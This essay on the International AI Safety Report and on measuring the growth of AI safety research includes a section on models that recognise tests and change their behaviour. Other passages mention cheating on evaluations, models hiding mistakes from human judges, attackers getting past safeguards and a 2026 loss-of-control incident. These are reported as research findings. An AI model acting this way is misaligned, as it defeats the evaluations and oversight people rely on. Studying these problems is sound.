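The British government set out the rules for the report in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (UK government, 2024). The Chair decides what the report covers, chooses the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on content and wording. Each country invited to Bletchley nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. Many nominees are academics, but some are officials, and Japan chose a Sony executive. If the panel cannot agree on a passage, the Chair decides, and members who still object can have their view printed in a footnote or appendix.

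The writers must show where experts disagree and may not recommend policies. They can use research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. The combined draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writing team decided which comments to accept. OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition but not the 2025 one, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reviewed only the 2025 edition.

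Britain owns the copyright and runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, with help from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. UK government (2025) described this as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, but it was still in place in February 2026. The institute therefore runs the secretariat and also produces some of the evidence the writers have to assess, through its own tests. The arrangement also affects how people see the project. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, called the first edition a "U.K. government report", although Bengio had made a point of securing the scientists' independence.

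### Why governments do not approve the text

The UK government has named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one inspiration for these rules. But the two bodies treat governments very differently. Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend the meeting and can reject a sentence that contradicts the assessment.

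Line-by-line approval makes the findings hard for governments to disown. In 2021 they approved the statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the climate, so none of them could easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. But approval takes time, and governments sometimes cut content. In 2014 they removed figures showing emissions by country income group from one summary, because the categories mattered in their negotiations.

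Bengio's report can be published every year, and no government can delete a sentence from it. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition. Under the IPCC's rules, it could have delayed the summary until the other governments agreed to change it.

The drawback is that governments have not agreed to any of the findings. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised tests of dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. Later in the month the edition was published, India hosted a summit whose declaration included neither measure and did not use the word "safety". Because India's government had not agreed to the report's findings, the declaration did not contradict anything it had approved.

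In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could amend the UN panel's annual report if two-thirds of its members agreed. The council would also approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. On a council of 30, removing a sentence would take 20 votes, so one reluctant government could no longer do it alone, but 11 governments could still block the report.

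### The first full edition

The interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), had 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 and covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. It addressed what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist for reducing them.

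On the first question, the experts reported that the best language models of 2019 could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, but those of 2024 could write short programs and summarise long documents. Developers had achieved this mostly by scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. The computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year. Developers had also begun to let trained models do more computation on each problem, for example by writing out intermediate steps.

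The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are harms, such as job losses, that come from the widespread use of AI. The table shows the risks under each heading in the two full editions.

| Class | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
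| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Job losses; the gap between countries in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Job losses; weaker human autonomy |

Scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and false medical or legal advice were already causing harm in 2025. Evidence on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was still emerging.

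The answer to the third question was rather discouraging. Tests of a model before release are mostly "spot checks" of its behaviour in particular situations, so they miss hazards that arise when people use it in others. Adversarial training, in which developers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving and train it to stop, makes the model more resistant to attacks, but attackers still find ways round it. Training on human feedback may teach a model to hide its mistakes when a question is too hard for the human judge, which is the old problem of scalable oversight. Combining several layers of monitoring and human supervision helps, but makes systems somewhat slower and more expensive. None of these methods gave the numerical estimates of risk that engineers expect in aviation or nuclear power.

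Bengio also listed changes since the interim version. Models had become markedly better at programming and scientific reasoning, and companies were investing heavily in agents. The experts added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and rearranged the text to highlight gaps in the evidence. They had found a fairly broad consensus that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that already posed by other models and technologies.

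The contributing experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Some expected slow progress and others extremely rapid progress, largely because they disagreed about whether more scaling would fix remaining weaknesses such as unreliability on long tasks. They also disagreed about loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. All but a few thought current systems were incapable of this. Some considered it implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report gave no probability for loss of control, and an average of such different views would have been misleading.

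### The evidence dilemma

The best-known idea in the 2025 edition is the "evidence dilemma". AI can change faster than researchers can study its effects, so governments often have to decide before the evidence is clear. Early measures may be useless or unnecessary, but harm may occur if governments wait. The report gives the example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

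A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 unit, that there is a 10% chance the risk is real, and that the full harm would be 100 units. (The figures are invented.) A government that acts now pays 1 and prevents the harm. A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If it is real, the government has to buy the precaution anyway and also suffers the fraction f of the harm that occurs before it reacts. Its expected cost is

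0.1 × (1 + 100f)

which is more than 1 if f is above 9%. In this example, it is better to act early even if waiting would let through only a tenth of the harm.

But early measures may fail, because nobody yet understands the problem well. If the precaution has a 50% chance of working, and a government whose precaution fails is no better off than one that waited, acting early is worthwhile only if f is above 19%. The argument for early action is therefore strongest when a risk could arrive suddenly and a defence that probably works already exists.

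A government can also pay for better evidence. Bengio described an information gap between AI companies and everyone else, and noted that some policies require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Other policies specify in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards, as the companies' frontier safety frameworks do. Those frameworks have since faced the same dilemma, because the tests meant to trigger safeguards can be inconclusive, as Anthropic's were for biological weapons.

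### Help with biological weapons

The experts' assessment of the biological weapons risk from AI changed considerably in less than two years. In May 2024 the interim report found no strong evidence that existing systems made such weapons easier to obtain. The few available studies had not clearly shown that a chatbot helped more than the internet did. In one study, which RAND published that January, some teams planned biological attacks using only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were.

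The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 cited new experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access. One major company had raised its assessment of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The report also noted that an attacker would still need substantial resources and skill, and that much of the relevant research is classified.

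With the next edition a year away, the team published two shorter updates. The first, on capabilities, appeared on 15 October 2025 (Australian government, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards, followed in November (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*). Anthropic had already activated its ASL-3 protections, and the October update reported that several developers had taken similar precautions. The November update looked at how well safeguards work and found that skilled attackers could still get past them.

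In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues explained that the companies took those precautions because, after testing their models, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. By then AI systems matched or beat experts at tasks such as troubleshooting virology experiments. It was still hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would hinder an attacker.

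The burden of proof shifted along with the evidence, from whether anyone had shown that AI helped, which the experts asked in 2024, to whether anyone could show that it didn't, which they asked in 2026. Much of the newer evidence consists of decisions by companies, and a company's decision to add safeguards because it is unsure does not show that its model is dangerous. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either.

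### Models that recognise a test

All of these assessments rely on tests, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2024 and early 2025, the experts' main concern about testing was that no set of tests covers every situation in which people will use a model. They also noted modest progress in the abilities a system would need to evade human oversight. The October 2025 update reported that, in experiments, some models could recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour.

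By February 2026, one of the main findings was that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues wrote that dangerous abilities might therefore go unnoticed before release. Some of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Bengio said this reasoning showed that the difference between their behaviour in tests and in real use was "not a coincidence".

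Simple arithmetic shows how much damage this does. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does anything harmful. If its true rate of harmful behaviour were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. Now suppose that the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. If r is its rate of harmful behaviour in real use, the testers are measuring only

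(1 − 0.9) × r

and the same clean record shows only that r is probably below 10%. If the model recognises every test, the record shows nothing about r at all. Running more tests of the same kind does not help in that case.

A model may recognise a test without having any bad intent. Many tests are plainly artificial, and a model might behave differently only because it treats them as puzzles. To show that recognition causes the good behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model identifies its situation as a test while keeping the task the same, which is difficult.

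Still, later evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report in The Decoder summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

### Half an hour or two working days

Bengio added a note to the 2025 edition because OpenAI had announced test results for a new model, o3, after the experts finished writing. The results included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that, he wrote, "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts assessed the risks.

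The 2026 edition became outdated just as quickly, for example in its statements on programming. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The accompanying press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), instead mentions tasks that take people "multiple hours".

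Both can be true, because the answer depends on how often the agent has to succeed. METR, whose measurements are the usual source for such claims, fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR has found that a model's 80% horizon is typically about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with h = 2.5 hours then succeeds half the time on tasks of two and a half hours and 80% of the time on tasks of half an hour. For 95% success, the tasks must take a person no more than about five minutes. An employer who needs dependable work and a security official who worries about a single successful attack should therefore look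 at different points on the same curve.

The 2026 edition used evidence from before December 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at a 50% horizon of about 5.3 hours, though METR later corrected its recent values downward by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the edition, reached about 12 hours. In May METR published a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the usual ratio holds, that version's 80% horizon was over three hours, about six times the "half an hour" given in the edition three months earlier.

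These later figures are less certain than the earlier ones. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and it could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because of cheating. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. But the general trend is clear. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold growth a year. Several later estimates are nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year. On this measure, a yearly report will be badly out of date before the next one appears.

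The forecasts also become outdated. The 2026 edition projected that, if progress continued at the current pace, AI would by 2030 be able to complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days. Within weeks of publication, Mythos was already close to doing so at 50% reliability.

### What critics say

Critics have objected to the report's scope from the start. Roel Dobbe argued in 2025 that it treated safety too much as a technical matter, a criticism similar to one he and Deborah Raji had made of *Concrete Problems*. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. The next edition dropped all four as separate subjects and focused on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. These included loss of control, which was largely theoretical, but not the well-documented problem of bias.

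Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope because governments most need help where scientific understanding is weakest, and because the UN's scientific panel would cover the wider effects. The panel has since done so in its July 2026 report, whose subjects include human rights, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua. The division of labour is sensible, but a minister who reads only Bengio's report will now get a less complete picture of the harm AI is doing.

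The selection of experts is also open to criticism. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, chooses the writers, and he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Based on the listed affiliations, only two of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group worked for institutions outside North America and Europe, and only one of 24 did in 2026.

The charge that Bengio picked people who agree with him is much weaker. Raji helped write the 2025 edition, and Dobbe commented informally on the next. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, prominent critics of exaggerated claims about AI, contributed to both editions, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. They worked alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are among the researchers most worried about AI. The senior advisers also include researchers from Brazil, Chile and China, but advisers have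 less influence than writers, so this only partly answers the complaint about geography.

Some of the evidence is thin, as the experts acknowledge. For risks that depend on future systems, they rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Companies also hold much of the best information about their models and publish what they choose. The editions mark industry sources with an asterisk, which is useful but cannot replace independent data. If the experts had left out the less certain risks, governments would have heard about them only after something had gone wrong.

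The hardest criticism to answer is that the report has had little visible effect on policy. Each full edition came out just before a summit, and neither summit produced commitments on the dangers it described. A fair reply is that the report is not allowed to make recommendations, so the inaction is the governments' responsibility. Bengio also thinks the debate has matured since 2023, when it was based mostly on opinion and theory. The report does at least circulate. Australia's government publishes the October update on its website, and The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covers a presentation of the 2026 edition at a Kenyan university.

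Finlay (2026) wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that Bengio's report, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and a planned report from the Global South had mostly developed in isolation. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, wanted the UN's Global Dialogue to connect these efforts.

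### Who backed it, and what has come since

A government backs the report by nominating someone to the panel, which does not mean that it endorses the contents.

| | Interim, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| International bodies | EU, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
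| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States was the only country to leave. The UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, still had an American member, a Commerce Department lawyer who had replaced the Biden administration's nominee. Bengio said that the American government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to support the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to the contents or did not want to take part in an international project. American scientists and companies did not withdraw, and researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton were among the writers.

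The administration's later statements suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* quotes President Trump telling the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The report hardly fits that description, since it recommends no policies. The absence of the United States matters more than any other country's would because it develops most of the models the report describes.

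No third edition or further update appears to have been published by late 2026. The closest thing to a newer assessment is the UN panel's September report on the Hugging Face attack. Bengio co-chairs that panel too. In February, he and his colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as having no clear path to regaining control. People did stop the attack in July, so Bengio and his colleagues may still have been right by that definition. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the UN panel uses a lower threshold, under which people have lost control if they cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows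 it. He said all three had come together in a real system in the summer of 2026.

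## How the field grew, and other accounts of its history

AI safety grew enormously between the 2015 open letter and the International AI Safety Report, but it is hard to show that the milestones of those years caused the growth. How much the field grew depends on what counts as AI safety, and people who define it differently choose different milestones for its history.

### Counting papers

In 2023 researchers wrote about 100, about 900 or more than 7,500 papers on AI safety, depending on the method of counting.

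The lowest figure covers only papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted for their main programmes. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, counting it as safety research if it dealt with misalignment or the dangers of advanced models. The model put most work on fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other classes.

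The middle figure comes from *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history based on a database of 323 events. It is the number of different preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) that matched a combined search for safety terms.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives the highest estimate, about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. That is an average of 7,500 a year, with an especially big rise in 2023. ETO trained a classifier on articles that CSET staff had labelled by hand. ETO counts research on making AI systems perform "their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use, including work on bias, noisy data and explaining a model's decisions. It ordinarily excludes research agendas, so it would probably leave out both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved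 Problems*.

ETO's broad count grew about fourfold between 2018 and 2023, but safety was still about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the same share for 2017 to 2022. Both percentages are six-year averages, so they don't show the rise in safety's annual share. Safety articles increased by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole more than doubled, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Safety's annual share may therefore have nearly doubled.

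The narrow count rose much faster. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 744 in 2025, about 83 times as many. Most of the increase came from safety's rising share of accepted papers, which grew by a factor of 18, from 0.33% to 6.07%. The total number of accepted papers grew by a factor of 4.5, from 2,701 to 12,249. Some of the rise in share may be relabelling, since authors had more reason to mention safety in an abstract once the subject was fashionable.

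Citations are a weaker measure. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The previous edition reported 33 for safety articles, but the fall may only reflect that newer papers have had less time to be cited. Citations are especially hard to interpret for agendas like *Concrete Problems*, because researchers often cite an agenda in their first paragraph to show which field they are in, and many would have done the same work without it.

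### Counting people and money

A September 2025 count estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The 2025 total is the sum of estimated staff at 115 organisations, so it omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety in ordinary computer science departments. It also includes people who work on other things. For example, it includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

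Company staff are the hardest to count. The 2025 list includes 25 people at OpenAI, 15 technical and 10 in governance. Mentat, summarising a Bloomberg column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, xAI's at two or three, and the total for four laboratories at about 373, or 3.4% of their employees. Hiring between the two counts might explain part of the eightfold difference for OpenAI, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

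*A genealogy of AI safety* lists individual grants totaling $764 million. It lists almost nothing before 2014, about $128 million from 2014 to 2019, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the dominant donor for most of this period. Its yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021.

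One grant shows how much the definition matters. Open Philanthropy's total rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was general support for OpenAI, which was building AI systems as well as studying their safety. Without that grant, the 2017 total would have been about $13 million.

State funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, although philanthropists have given more over the whole period. The state total is rough. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts funding for the British institute and its related programmes at about $159 million since 2023, which is only two years of the institute's current budget. It also counts all $20 million of the NSF programme as government money, although Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of it.

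The biggest omission is probably what companies spend on their own researchers. If each of the 373 people in the Bloomberg count cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the annual total would be about $187 million, equal to a quarter of all the grants listed since 2005.

### The dates side by side

The table shows the two yearly series alongside the milestones. The conference figure for 2026 covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet met.

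| Year | Milestones | Safety papers at the three conferences | Share of accepted papers | Safety preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ICLR workshop | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | – | 26 | 0.7% | – |
| 2021 | Unsolved Problems | 31 | 0.7% | 351 |
| 2022 | – | 48 | 1.0% | 427 |
| 2023 | Bletchley | 101 | 1.5% | 890 |
| 2024 | Seoul, interim report | 370 | 4.2% | 2,191 |
| 2025 | First full report, Paris | 744 | 6.1% | 3,813 |
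| 2026 | Second report, New Delhi | 999 | 8.3% | – |

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause all came in the year before the Bletchley summit. Any of them could have caused the jump after 2023 by drawing researchers in. Authors had to submit papers for ICLR's May 2024 meeting by the end of September 2023, a month before the summit, so some of the work that appears after Bletchley in the table was complete before it. The field's growth could also have helped bring about the summit, because governments were more likely to hold one on a subject that was already attracting attention.

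Two other parts of the series fit badly with the idea that the milestones drove the growth. By 2019 the field had its open letter, *Concrete Problems* and the Asilomar principles, yet only 9 of 2,701 accepted papers were about safety. And the number of safety papers kept rising after the governments at Paris and New Delhi largely dropped the subject.

The low figure for 2019 doesn't show that the early documents failed, because a student who read *Concrete Problems* in 2016 might not have published a first safety paper until 2020. The conference count also excludes workshops, and the ICLR workshop alone accepted 35 papers in 2019, almost four times the total for the three main programmes. Attitudes had been changing too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give safety a higher priority,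 compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The two surveys may have defined safety differently, so the true change could be smaller.

The papers' sources are a better clue than their dates. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available texts did (16%). The organisations that grew up around the early milestones apparently mattered a great deal while the field was tiny, but most of its later growth came from people outside them. Those people may still have joined because the milestones had made the subject respectable, which a count of papers cannot rule out.

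### Engineers before philosophers

One rival history treats AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, rooted in work to make aircraft and medicines safe and software reliable. The strongest evidence for it comes from *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), who worried that linking safety to human extinction would drive away researchers who cared about other dangers, and that people who doubted the extinction scenarios would resist all safety measures.

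The review finished searching two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential works added 117. Screening the titles, abstracts and full texts left 383. The review excluded papers that were too specific to one application or did not state a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation.

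Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that cause a classifier to fail. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which included the few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI. Papers most often presented a new algorithm with experimental tests, and only about 10% offered an algorithm with a mathematical proof. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety naturally extends older engineering practice.

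The search partly determined this result. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search brought in papers on older classification methods that have little to do with what Bostrom or Amodei meant by safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the indexes also exclude most preprints and the online forums where people discuss loss of control. Their review shows convincingly that the literature on ordinary failures is large, but it can't show what share of all safety work it makes up.

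Similarities between AI safety and safety engineering also do not prove that one grew out of the other. Aviation engineers and AI researchers may both study reliability without having learned it from each other. Some links are well documented. The 2015 priorities document mentions a verified operating system, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges the influence of safety engineering. But a defender of the usual account can point out that aircraft engineers do not have to deal with a machine that learns to disable its off switch. Safety engineering had few ready methods for that kind of problem, and the 2015 and 2016 documents gave researchers a way to study it.

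### Documented harm and the 83% figure

A history of fairness and accountability would have different landmarks. One is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were least accurate for darker-skinned women. Another is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Raji and Dobbe's critique of *Concrete Problems* belongs to this tradition. Its researchers start with people an AI system has already harmed, and ask who built the system and whose interests it serves.

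Whether this is a rival history or part of the same one depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *Gender Shades* is safety research on that view, but they find the view in tension with how people in the field talk about AI safety.

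Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. Their main finding was that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

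That number needs some care. By their definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have to be purely both. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who are 51% of those in the network, and the result depends on where the calculation puts them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. If there is one collaboration across the divide, those rates imply 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The overall share within groups is then

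(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which matches the published figure exactly. The calculation apparently sorted everyone into two camps, although half of the regular authors had worked in both.

The divide is still real, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, but that figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the whole network. Co-authorship also doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work.

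Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep the ethics and safety groups apart. People on the ethics side say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people already being harmed. People on the safety side find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. The dispute over the scope of the Bletchley summit largely repeated the first argument. That argument is strongest where the groups compete for a fixed resource, such as a minister's time, and weaker for research on finding hidden faults in a model, which both groups can use.

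### Donors and a movement

A third history focuses on funding and the people who directed it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the community to the ideas of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk and AI safety. They describe four ways the community developed and spread its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In this history, career advice that persuades a physics student to switch to AI safety may matter as much as an open letter.

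The abstract of a talk on the research at Princeton CITP argues that members of the community now work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the global debate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building its own intellectual world, the community avoided some of academia's bad habits but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

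Much of the story so far supports this account. Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 grants, four of its friends and advisers co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and the NSF programme would not have existed without Open Philanthropy. Its name appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than about ten.

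But donors' spending is a poor predictor of which subjects grew. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, although preprints on narrower technical forms of interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had pledged about $160 million and paid out $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The number of safety preprints doubled the following year. Other donors and governments soon provided more money, which may explain some of that growth, but the field evidently did not depend on any one pledge.

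The charge that a movement funded the field also doesn't show whether its ideas were right or wrong. Defenders can answer that somebody had to pay for research that universities and companies neglected, and that unusual funding isn't evidence against a result other people can check.

### Products as milestones

In a history centered on the laboratories, the decisive dates are the releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a university could have afforded to train a leading language model, but OpenAI made the breakthrough in 2018. Academic research followed the products. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024.

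Training on human feedback is the best single case. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on it and closely related methods in 2021, 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT showed that the technique could make a popular product. By then, many people using the technique no longer thought of it as safety research.

Companies also control much of the evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outsiders who want to study AI systems in use will probably need either legal protection and purpose-built access or partnerships with the companies. But researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most a tenth of the safety papers in the conference count, and these laboratories influence the field mainly by producing what other researchers study.

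This history explains the timing of the growth after 2022 better than the others do, but it explains less well why a method for learning from human preferences was ready when OpenAI needed one. *Concrete Problems* described a problem in 2016, and two of its authors helped develop the method in 2017 to deal with that problem.

Defenders of the usual account can therefore claim, more modestly, that its documents gave scattered researchers a shared list of problems. The rival studies partly support this. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems of 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included both the 2015 priorities document and *Concrete Problems* among their 11 starting papers, and adapted their risk categories from DeepMind's framework. People evidently use these texts to decide what AI safety is. But this makes the measurements somewhat circular,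 since a search that begins with *Concrete Problems* will tend to find a field that looks descended from it.
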